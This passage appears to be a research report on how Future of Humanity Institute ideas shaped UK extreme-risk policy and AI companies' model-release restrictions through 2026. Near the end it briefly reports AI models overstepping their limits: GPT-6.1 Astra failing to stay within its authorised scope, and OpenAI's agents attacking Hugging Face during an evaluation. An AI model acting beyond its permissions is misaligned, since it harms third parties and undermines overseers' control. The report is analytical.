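Advocates of open models weighed the benefits and risks differently, and some questioned the motives behind warnings of danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted the paper's central claim alongside statements by two prominent AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the benefits of open platforms for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity were "overwhelming". Andrew Ng accused lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open source, of exaggerating the danger so that governments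 would require licences. Ng's suspicion of companies is reasonable, and GovAI advises some that sell closed models, but an argument can be sound even if a company profits from it. Neither man addresses the proposed alternatives in the passages CSET quotes.

An issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) made a more detailed case for open models. Small businesses, for example, can choose among open models with different strengths, often at a lower price than closed ones. Open models are also more transparent, especially if the developer publishes the training data too. The brief recommended that policy support open models while funding work to monitor their risks and develop safeguards.

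The two sides agree on more than the quotations from LeCun and Ng suggest, since both see benefits in openness and want someone to watch for harm. They disagree about whether the alternatives to publishing a model are good enough. Seger and colleagues have a stronger answer on outside scrutiny than on the distribution of power. An auditor with special access can probably learn most of what a published model would reveal. A small business that depends on a company's interface is in a weaker position, because the company can raise the price or withdraw the service, and a seat on an advisory panel would do little to make up for that.

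Their recommendation also works only if every developer able to build such a model follows it. Anderljung co-wrote the 2024 paper on societal adaptation, which starts from the observation that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

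## UK policy on extreme risks and advanced AI

Sandberg makes more specific claims about FHI's influence on the British government than about its influence on any AI company. He reports that Parliament invited eight FHI staff to speak, junior researchers worked in government on secondment, FHI co-wrote a report on national resilience that a minister mentioned favourably, and the Prime Minister quoted a book by FHI's Toby Ord at the United Nations. Governments publish more of their deliberations than companies do, so readers can check most of this and see what policy followed.

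### Witnesses, secondments and speeches

The eight people include Bostrom, Ord, Dafoe and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who warned MPs in January 2023 that superhuman AI could kill everyone. An invitation from a committee does not show that anyone acted on the person's advice.

*Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord's submission to a House of Lords committee on risk planning, is a better test because he made specific requests in it. He asked the government to appoint a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at very roughly one in six, and said philanthropists might provide about £5m in additional funding. The government did not create the post.

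Ord was also one of many contributors to the select committee's inquiry. CSIC's *Government responds select committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning* reports 99 written submissions and 85 witnesses over 29 sessions. CSIC is a Cambridge engineering centre whose founding head sat on the committee.

Sandberg doesn't name the researchers who went on secondment or the departments they joined. GovAI's biography of Markus Anderljung lists a secondment to the Cabinet Office, so Sandberg's claim is at least partly right. Any changes Anderljung made there are not publicly known.

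Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, launched a consultation on a national resilience strategy in July 2021. In *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*, Mordaunt (2021) said the government needed to follow the work of organisations like "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" to understand humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. She was praising the Future of Humanity Institute, though she got its name slightly wrong, and she did not mention its report. She called climate change "a truly existential risk for all of us" and spent most of the speech on the pandemic, local emergency planning and volunteers.

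Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations in September 2021. He began *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021) by observing that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years, which makes humanity a teenager. The transcript, *UK Boris Johnson UN General Assembly 2021 Speech Transcript* (Johnson, 2021), has him quoting Ord's line that people are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson was urging other governments to act on climate change before a summit in Glasgow, although Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand from climate change and about one in ten from AI. Britain had already written its net-zero target into law two years before the speech.

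### "Future Proof"

The co-written report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), contains far more that a government could act on. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published it in June 2021. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther led a group of eleven contributors, five of them at FHI and several others at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jade Leung, who had left FHI's governance programme for OpenAI, helped write the chapter on AI.

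The 19 recommendations cover biosecurity, AI, government risk management, and research. Nine have annual costs attached, totalling about £53m, of which £35m would buy computing power for research on AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI. Ord and colleagues compared such sums with the more than £300bn that Covid-19 cost Britain in 2020.

Ord and colleagues thought the main problem was that nobody was clearly responsible for making sure departments prepared. They proposed a risk management model from industry known as the "three lines of defence". Small units in each department would manage particular risks from day to day. A Chief Risk Officer would check their plans and hold ministers to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole system and report to Parliament.

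Two of FHI's three ideas have left traces, although none appears by name. Ord and colleagues warned that a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses by imagining an attack, may find new vulnerabilities in areas such as biosecurity, and that officials should think carefully before publishing them. They also warned that hostile actors could misuse the results of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and wanted similar caution about hazardous AI research. These warnings describe information hazards without using the term, but biologists had given the same warnings for years.

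The other trace is of differential technological development, Bostrom's recommendation to advance defences while restricting dangers. Ord and colleagues complained that AI safety received far less money than private efforts to make AI more capable. They proposed a £3m prize for software that could identify an unknown pathogen from the genetic material in a patient's sample, which would help doctors recognise a new disease in its first few cases. They also wanted tighter control of machines that make DNA. After the pandemic in 2020, however, a health minister would probably have seen the case for this approach without Bostrom's paper.

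### What the government did with the recommendations

Several of the reforms were under way before "Future Proof" came out. In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute quoted Angus Mercer, a lead author, as saying that the government had already committed to an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a review of biosecurity. His group wanted extreme risks at the centre of all three.

| Recommendation in 2021 | What followed | Assessment |
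|---|---|---|
| Put extreme risks into the resilience strategy | A Resilience Framework in December 2022 | Strategy already planned |
| Improve the national risk assessment | Officials extended its horizon from two years to five for non-malicious risks | Review already under way |
| Chief Risk Officer and independent institute | A Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office, and no institute | Mostly rejected |
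| Biosecurity Leadership Council | A council of that name in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy | Adopted |
| Screen all synthetic DNA orders | Voluntary guidance in October 2024 | Partly adopted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | A promise in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control | Partly adopted |
| Track progress in AI | The AI Safety Institute in 2023 | Adopted later, on a much larger scale |
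| Remove "pure time preference" from the Treasury's discount rate | The Treasury kept its standard rate of 3.5% in 2022 | Ignored |

The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the closest match because the government used the same name. But Ord and colleagues had pointed to the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a possible model, and officials could have copied that council directly. Under the DNA guidance, suppliers should check both the sequence and the customer. The guidance came five months after the White House published a similar framework, so American policy is at least as likely a source.

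Ord and colleagues recommended keeping AI out of nuclear weapons systems altogether, because a false alarm could lead to an accidental launch. The UK government promised only to keep political control over the decision to launch, which still allows AI in the systems that detect an attack or carry orders.

The proposal to change the Treasury's discount rate was the most philosophical and the least successful. The Treasury more readily accepted the cheap, practical parts of the network's programme. The Treasury uses the discount rate to compare costs and benefits at different dates, and part of the rate reflects a preference for having benefits sooner. Ord and colleagues wanted to set that part at zero, so that benefits would not count for less merely because they went to people born later. This proposal follows closely from FHI's work on the long-term future.

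Of FHI's ideas, the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer went furthest in Parliament. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021), the report of a committee to which Ord had submitted evidence, proposed a new office for preparedness led by a Chief Risk Officer. The government preferred to strengthen the Cabinet Office. *2022 Comments on Bolstering UK's Resilience* (Malthouse, 2022) announced a National Resilience Framework Team to support COBR, the unit that runs the national response to emergencies. Ministers thus accepted that central government should plan ahead, but not that an outsider should audit them.

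In a similar, earlier case, Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis of FHI proposed a national institute for biological security in 2020, and that December a joint parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated national centre. The government did not accept the recommendation when it replied in March 2021. Both cases suggest that FHI had more success with committees, which can recommend a new body without paying for it, than with the departments that would have to give up money or authority.

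In the week of Mordaunt's speech, Ord and Dannreuther welcomed the government's new attention to extreme risks but asked for "a concrete plan of action". In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, in February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer were still asking for annual meetings of the world's Chief Risk Officers, a post Britain had not created. "Future Proof" had called for a treaty on risks to humanity's future, but the new paper more modestly suggested starting with "light structures and processes" among like-minded countries.

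### The pandemic as a rival cause

FHI had made its case to the British government long before 2021. In 2014, Ord and Nick Beckstead contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The argument alone was apparently not enough to change policy before the pandemic. In July 2019, the government stood down the ministerial committee that dealt with threats and hazards, reportedly to free people to prepare for a no-deal Brexit.

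Covid-19 then discredited the official system. When the Lords debated their committee's report in January 2023, the chair recalled that planners had thought a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). By then, about 211,000 people in Britain had died of Covid-19. Another committee member complained in the same debate that officials rarely thought more than two years ahead. He had joined the committee after reading *On the Future* by the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, so members' interest in existential risk did not always come from Oxford.

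Mordaunt and Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, appeared before the committee two weeks after "Future Proof" was published. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Hargreaves described a new programme for catastrophic emergencies, a national situation centre to collect data, and work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on how officials assess risks. Neither witness mentioned FHI or its report. These projects must have started before the report was published, and Hargreaves attributed the need for several of them to Covid.

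The pandemic is therefore the main reason the government reformed its planning, but it doesn't fully explain which reforms were available. Ministers who had just failed to foresee a pandemic could easily have prepared only for the next one. Ord and colleagues urged them not to "fight the last war", and Mordaunt used almost the same phrase in July. It is an old military saying, so she may not have taken it from them. Ord and colleagues had at least given the government a costed list of other dangers while it was willing to listen. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report to leaders around the world, arguing that the pandemic was a chance to rethink other unlikely but disastrous risks.

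That wider view has lasted, although it is now harder to trace to Oxford. A later ministerial speech, *Everyone has a role to play in building our national resilience*, describes a Resilience Action Plan published in July 2025 and a separate analysis of chronic risks, problems such as climate change that build up over many years.

### From ChatGPT to the AI Safety Institute

In its National AI Strategy, published on the day of Johnson's speech in September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The wording is in the tradition of *Superintelligence*, and "Future Proof" had described the same danger three months earlier. But most of the strategy was about investment, skills and economic growth, and the government did not set up a body to test advanced models for another two years.

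OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the politics of AI. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100m in initial funding. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. At first, ministers spoke as much about building British AI as about controlling it. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks of AI. Sunak then announced an international summit and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

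Two people connect this sequence to "Future Proof". One is Leung, who became the Institute's chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In 2021 she had helped to recommend that the government build its own capacity to monitor progress in AI, perhaps through a new body, for £600,000 a year. The Institute later did this with a far larger budget. Hers is the best-documented case of someone from FHI carrying a proposal into the British government. But she worked at OpenAI in between, and her technical and commercial experience there may have mattered more to ministers than her years in Oxford.

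The other is Matthew Clifford, a start-up investor who helped set up the taskforce and was one of Sunak's two representatives in preparing the summit. In June 2021 he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis for his podcast, in an episode also called *Future Proof*, so he knew the group's argument two years before he could act on it. However, they mostly discussed biosecurity, and he had many other sources on AI.

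The taskforce's advisory board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Officials who worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons have their own reasons to want early access to powerful models. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, which suggests that security concerns had become the easiest motive to defend politically.

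The companies also had something to gain, since a company facing demands for regulation might well prefer a capable tester without legal powers. They promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models in June 2023, but the Institute had no power to stop a release. It is hard to imagine the government founding the Institute in 2023 without ChatGPT. But if people had not already been thinking about extreme risks, ministers might have set up a body more concerned with jobs, copyright or bias.

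### What the Institute publishes

The UK AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, said in its February 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop developers or others from manipulating the tests. It promised to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

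In May 2024 the Institute published its first results, which covered five language models identified only by colours. It had written more than 600 questions to test expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and it published the scores but not the questions. In the same month it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use and alter. It later published joint reports with its American counterpart that named the models they had tested.

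The UK AI Security Institute treats its testing tool, test questions and findings separately, and withholds the parts most useful to someone planning an attack. This is consistent with Bostrom's *Information Hazards*, but each decision also has an ordinary explanation. Test questions are useless if developers can prepare their models for them, companies share unreleased models only if the tester protects their secrets, and officials who handle intelligence are used to classifying it. The Institute's stated reason, preventing manipulation, fits the first of these explanations rather than Bostrom's theory.

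The papers from the 2023 summit follow a similar pattern. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration used none of FHI's three terms. The government also issued a guide to good practice for AI companies, which covers capability thresholds, protection of model weights and a system for reporting vulnerabilities, a practice taken from computer security. The term "frontier", which the summit papers used often, came more from recent work by GovAI and the companies than from Bostrom.

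An international agreement could weaken the unilateralist's curse among governments, but the Bletchley Declaration did not require anyone to withhold a model that other countries thought dangerous. British policy also followed only part of differential technological development, which calls for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute funds research on making AI safe, but in January 2025 the government accepted Matt Clifford's plan to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030.

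### Undue influence or scarce expertise

Critics objected that a small network had gained too much access. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico reported that people associated with effective altruism had helped turn Sunak's attention towards hypothetical catastrophes. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics signed an open letter complaining that the event focused too much on remote existential risks, and that the government had marginalised the workers and communities AI was already affecting.

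The history of "Future Proof" partly supports this complaint. Lord Rees and Lord Browne both endorsed the report while sitting on the Lords committee examining the same subject, and Browne was also a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre. Leung worked for a company whose products the AI chapter might lead the government to regulate. The acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, who had just helped to found another such company. Ord told the same Lords committee that philanthropists might help to pay. None of this was secret, and all of it is common in think-tank work, but several supporters of the same proposals who appeared independent belonged to one circle of acquaintances.

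The usual reply is that the government had few other people to ask. In 2021 Ord and colleagues described technical AI expertise across government as "sorely lacking". Hogarth reported in September 2023 that his department had only one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience when he arrived three months earlier. Few people outside the companies had studied how such systems might cause a catastrophe, and those who had were likely to know one another. During the hearing with Mordaunt, Lord Mair had also pressed her to consult dissenting outside experts and not "just the usual suspects", and she invited the committee to send her names.

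This is a good reason to consult the network, but a weaker reason to let it set the agenda. A specialist in pandemics or AI safety can tell ministers how to reduce a risk, but has no special authority on whether that risk matters more than discrimination or unemployment. Adding more people from the same circle to a panel would also do little to correct the errors they share.

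## How companies have restricted models since GPT-4

The British institute that tests advanced models can't stop a company from releasing one, so the decision usually stays with the developer. Far more money has depended on that decision since 2023 than in 2019, when OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2 and lost little by delaying it. If FHI's ideas guide companies, they should do so even when restraint is expensive. Turning away customers for a finished model is therefore better evidence of their influence than keeping a training method secret.

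The table lists six decisions. The last column is partly inference, since companies rarely discuss what a restriction costs or saves them.

| Model | Stated reason | What the company restricted | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Competition and safety | Details of size, data and training | Hiding them from rivals |
| OpenAI's open-weight models (2025) | More safety tests | Release date, by about three weeks | Customers wanted the models |
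| Meta's Muse Spark (2026) | Safety concerns, raised the year before | Weights | Recovering a large investment |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Risk of cyberattacks | Access, except for chosen organisations | Lost sales, but closer ties with large customers |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's highest cyber threshold | Advanced hacking functions | Could still sell the rest |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Model did not reliably stay within its permissions | The whole release | Lost sales, but less legal exposure |

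### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's exam results at length but not its size, hardware, training data or training method. It gave two reasons for the omissions, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without explaining which applied to which detail. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published the number of parameters in GPT-3.

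OpenAI planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This plan was a little like the wider consultation Bostrom and colleagues recommended. But OpenAI would choose the advisers and had already decided what to leave out of the report.

OpenAI did publish evidence that GPT-4's performance had been predictable. It had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Rivals learned that a company can estimate the result of a huge training run before paying for it. Bostrom would call that an idea hazard, and for anyone worried about speeding up the field, it may have been the most hazardous finding in the report. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for sharing it, which was that forecasting a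 model's abilities helps developers prepare for them. Still, the company's choices are easier to explain by commercial interest than by concern about information hazards, because it withheld details that competitors could copy but published a result that might encourage them to invest.

### What the GPT-4 system card cites

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and the company's precautions against them, contains the clearest reference to FHI's work of any release document discussed here. Its section on "acceleration" describes the danger that a launch will intensify competition, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI cited this danger as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch. It quoted its Charter's promise to assist a rival in the footnotes and referred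 readers to *Racing to the Precipice*, the FHI report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for background.

This citation is much better evidence than one in an academic survey, because OpenAI placed it in the passage that explains a delay. It isn't conclusive, because it supports a general worry about races that OpenAI had already expressed in 2018, and the company might have spent the same six months on testing for ordinary reasons.

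OpenAI also considered how the launch might affect the race. It recruited forecasters with good records to predict how changes in timing, publicity and method of sale would alter the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without the extra delay and demonstrated it in a live broadcast the same day. Microsoft then confirmed that its search engine, Bing, had already been using the model for five weeks.

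OpenAI commissioned an answer to a question from the literature on AI races, but did not act on the answer. It partly defended its approach to publicity by arguing that a quiet announcement achieves less when people can try striking new abilities for themselves. It described the timing of the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. That literature seems to have influenced what OpenAI studied and perhaps led it to delay the launch by six months, but not by a further six months.

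Differential technological development appears in the GPT-4 system card, but information hazards and the unilateralist's curse do not appear in its main text or references. OpenAI cited the 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues in a footnote to explain that the card concentrates on dangers in order to encourage more work on safety. It did not use the idea to decide when to release the model or which defence to wait for. The card also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a passage on AI systems that seek power. As with the Charter, OpenAI drew more on FHI's work about advanced AI and races than on its theories of disclosure.

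### Meta and OpenAI change places on open weights

Meta published the weights of its main Llama models in 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that publishing weights cost Meta little because, unlike those companies, it did not make its money selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama in April 2026.

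Zuckerberg's later reason is compatible with Bostrom's paper on information hazards. But the danger of publishing weights was well known in 2023, when GovAI's researchers and others described it, and Meta published its weights anyway. By the time Zuckerberg gave that reason, Meta was spending far more on AI and had more reason to want revenue from it. It still released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

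In the spring of 2025, OpenAI promised an open-weight model. It postponed the release in June and again in July, when Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were published. It released two models on 5 August, about three weeks after the last planned date. Competition does not easily explain the delay, since customers were waiting and rivals were publishing open models almost monthly.

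OpenAI's researchers used some of the time to imitate an attacker, training the larger model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks. They found that even then it fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. They also compared it with open-weight models that other developers had already published, and concluded that it would add little to what was available. That comparison makes sense for estimating the extra harm from one release, but it also makes each developer's standard depend on what less cautious developers have already released. Someone following Bostrom and colleagues would instead ask whether those earlier releases had been mistakes.

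### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

Anthropic instead started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Launch partners included Amazon, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations to give defenders a "head start". It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

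thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from public use entirely. That overlooks the small GPT-2 that anyone could download on the first day, and the months in 2022 when Anthropic kept the first Claude to itself. The post draws a more useful contrast between the reasons. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of general caution about what it might do, whereas Anthropic had already watched Mythos Preview do the dangerous thing.

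None of FHI's three terms appears in the parts of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that explain the release decision, or in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update on the first weeks of the programme. Anthropic's conduct still fits differential technological development better than most decisions do. It delayed a dangerous capability, gave it to defenders first, and could report what they did with it. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

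Anthropic's own scan of open-source software shows why a head start may not be enough:

| Stage, by late May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Confirmed as serious, of 1,752 that people had checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, though many of the reports were recent. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches as fast as the model found flaws.

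Anthropic planned to release the model generally once it had developed stronger safeguards against misuse, and did not promise to wait until defenders had repaired the flaws. In the terms used by Sandbrink and colleagues, it was waiting for a safety technology while using the delay to advance a defensive one. Either counts as differential development, and doing both is probably better than doing only one. But the company could finish its safeguards before defenders had repaired most of the flaws.

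Computer security practice explains the details at least as well as the theory of information hazards, which isn't needed to justify keeping an unrepaired flaw secret. Anthropic followed the usual 90-day rule for disclosing flaws, which it described as the industry's longstanding convention, and withheld specifics until users had time to update.

Anthropic's publicity for the model fits the idea of attention hazards poorly. The company announced that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, telling attackers that such flaws existed and that AI could find them. A leaked draft, quoted by Platformer, had already warned of a coming wave of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic may have judged that the warning would help defenders more than attackers, and a programme involving dozens of companies could hardly have stayed secret.

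The restriction had drawbacks, but they were probably smaller than they look. Anthropic went on selling its other models and gained close relationships with some of the world's largest software buyers. The restriction also didn't last long. By June the company had released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described as the best publicly available model. The public waited only about two months for a large improvement, though thezvi's assessment does not establish that Fable was as dangerous as Mythos Preview without safeguards.

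### Thresholds and OpenAI's Astra models

The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks have a mixed record of controlling releases. If they consistently did so, there would be little need to look for the influence of FHI's ideas, or any others, in individual decisions.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision about Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for helping people create new chemical or biological weapons, and that the risk of catastrophe from such weapons would stay low even after a general release. The company's most expensive restriction therefore rested on a separate judgement about hacking.

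In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could still sell nearly everything else the model does, so this restriction cost it much less than withholding the whole model would have.

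OpenAI's rule was simpler in 2024. According to its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. The comparison with 2026 isn't exact, because a very capable model with excellent safeguards could have scored "medium" under the old rule. But a company that writes its own thresholds can revise them when following them becomes expensive, so they are weak evidence of an independent constraint.

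OpenAI's next decision concerned a different danger. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Withholding a finished product was expensive. But OpenAI was also still dealing with July's attack on Hugging Face by its own agents, and a similar attack from a customer's computer could have brought lawsuits and new laws.

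FHI's three ideas have little bearing on a case like this because they concern the spread of information and technology, and a model that exceeds its permissions can do damage without leaving the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation. Anthropic had recognised the problem in February, when it held a 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely. The relevant FHI work is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns of systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, though by 2026 companies had more immediate evidence of this.

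### Does anyone defer to a more cautious rival?

A company guided by the unilateralist's curse would sometimes hold back a model it believed safe because its rivals had held back theirs. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues applied the curse to AI companies in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They argued that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the remaining 10% may be the most likely to deploy powerful models, so publishing research openly favours the careless groups. They proposed that each laboratory set up a board to review catastrophic risks, complete a questionnaire before publishing, and store its findings in a private, dated archive that could prove who made a discovery first.

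This use of the theory is looser than the original. Bostrom and colleagues described groups that all mean well and differ only in their estimates, whereas a careless group is a problem even if it estimates the danger correctly. Wasil and colleagues mainly advise laboratories to keep knowledge from less careful groups, not to doubt their own optimism. A leading company could comfortably accept that advice, though Wasil and colleagues admit that restricting information will sometimes conflict with a company's interests.

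No company in the six cases said it was deferring to a more cautious rival. The clearest counterexample to such deference is Meta's release of its Llama models while three leading competitors were keeping comparable models closed. Meta may not have learned much from their restraint, since all three sold access to their models and had a commercial reason not to give them away. The principle of conformity is generally difficult to apply in business because a company can learn from its rivals' caution only if it can separate their judgement of the danger from their interest in secrecy.

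Written policies, by contrast, conflict with the theory. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conflict is limited in this case, because a second release may add little harm if a rival has already released something equally dangerous.

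Anthropic's change of February 2026 conflicts more directly with Bostrom and colleagues' calculation, in which a laboratory's bar for release rises as others become able to act. Semafor reported that under the third version of its scaling policy, which replaced the promise of 2023, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A close competitor therefore removes a reason to stop, even if that competitor has released nothing.

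The new policy did add requirements that Anthropic publish regular reports on the overall risk from all its models and explain how a significantly more capable model changes that assessment. Readers can now learn more about the danger, though they have less assurance than before that the company will stop because of it.

The policy looks better in light of FHI's other work. Anthropic's rule for itself draws nearly the same distinction as Bostrom's openness paper, between a developer with a comfortable lead and one in a close race. Two months later, Anthropic acted consistently with this rule when it restricted Mythos Preview, which outside tests then ranked first at exploiting software flaws. Bostrom's analysis predicts when companies will show restraint, but he was describing a danger, and a policy that follows his prediction does not remove it.

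When a single company holds back a model, the lead it gains is often short, evidently months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the same gap held for hacking, a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day would reach the 90-day deadline about a month before an open-weight model could find it. For a flaw reported in the second month or later, the open-weight model might arrive before the deadline. However, the average gap for general ability may not apply to hacking, and Anthropic reported that maintainers took only two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

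That is a good argument for the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. This is the closest the record comes to one company following another's caution, but Altman was accepting more scrutiny, not withholding a model because Amodei thought it dangerous. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If the companies agreed on a common pace and accepted it even when they individually disagreed, they would be applying the principle of conformity, whether or not they knew of it.

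### Which explanation fits best

Competition explains more of these decisions than any other factor. It explains why OpenAI hid GPT-4's training method but published evidence that such models were worth building, why Meta closed its weights when it needed a return on them, and why Anthropic made its pause depend on its lead. It also explains why companies prefer restrictions that leave most of a product on sale. It does not explain the two most expensive restrictions, which were Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

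In both of those cases the company had seen its own model do something dangerous. OpenAI also tested its open-weight models, and released them after researchers failed to make them dangerous enough to withhold. By contrast, OpenAI did not delay GPT-4 by the extra six months its forecasters wanted, despite their forecast that launching sooner would intensify the race. Most of the record since 2023 fits a pattern in which companies restrict what they have seen cause trouble, for as long as competition allows. That pattern leaves little room for precaution based on theory alone, which was mainly what FHI offered.

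Security practice better explains how companies restricted models than why they restricted them at all. Under that practice, a company informs defenders first and attackers as late as possible, and Anthropic followed it closely. Formal thresholds are a fitting explanation for GPT-6 Astra but not for Mythos Preview. Fear of liability is a plausible explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, which came so soon after the attack on Hugging Face, but it is difficult to test because companies don't publish their lawyers' advice.

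Of FHI's ideas, differential technological development has the strongest case for having influenced these restrictions, because Anthropic delayed a capability and used the time to build defences against it. But coordinated disclosure, a rule for handling individual software flaws, would have led to the same conduct, and Anthropic cited that rule rather than Bostrom's idea. Bostrom's idea may still have made Anthropic's staff readier to apply the rule to a whole model. The concept of information hazards fits nearly every case, including ordinary commercial secrecy, so it predicts very little. The unilateralist's curse makes a more specific prediction, but the companies' written policies contradict it.
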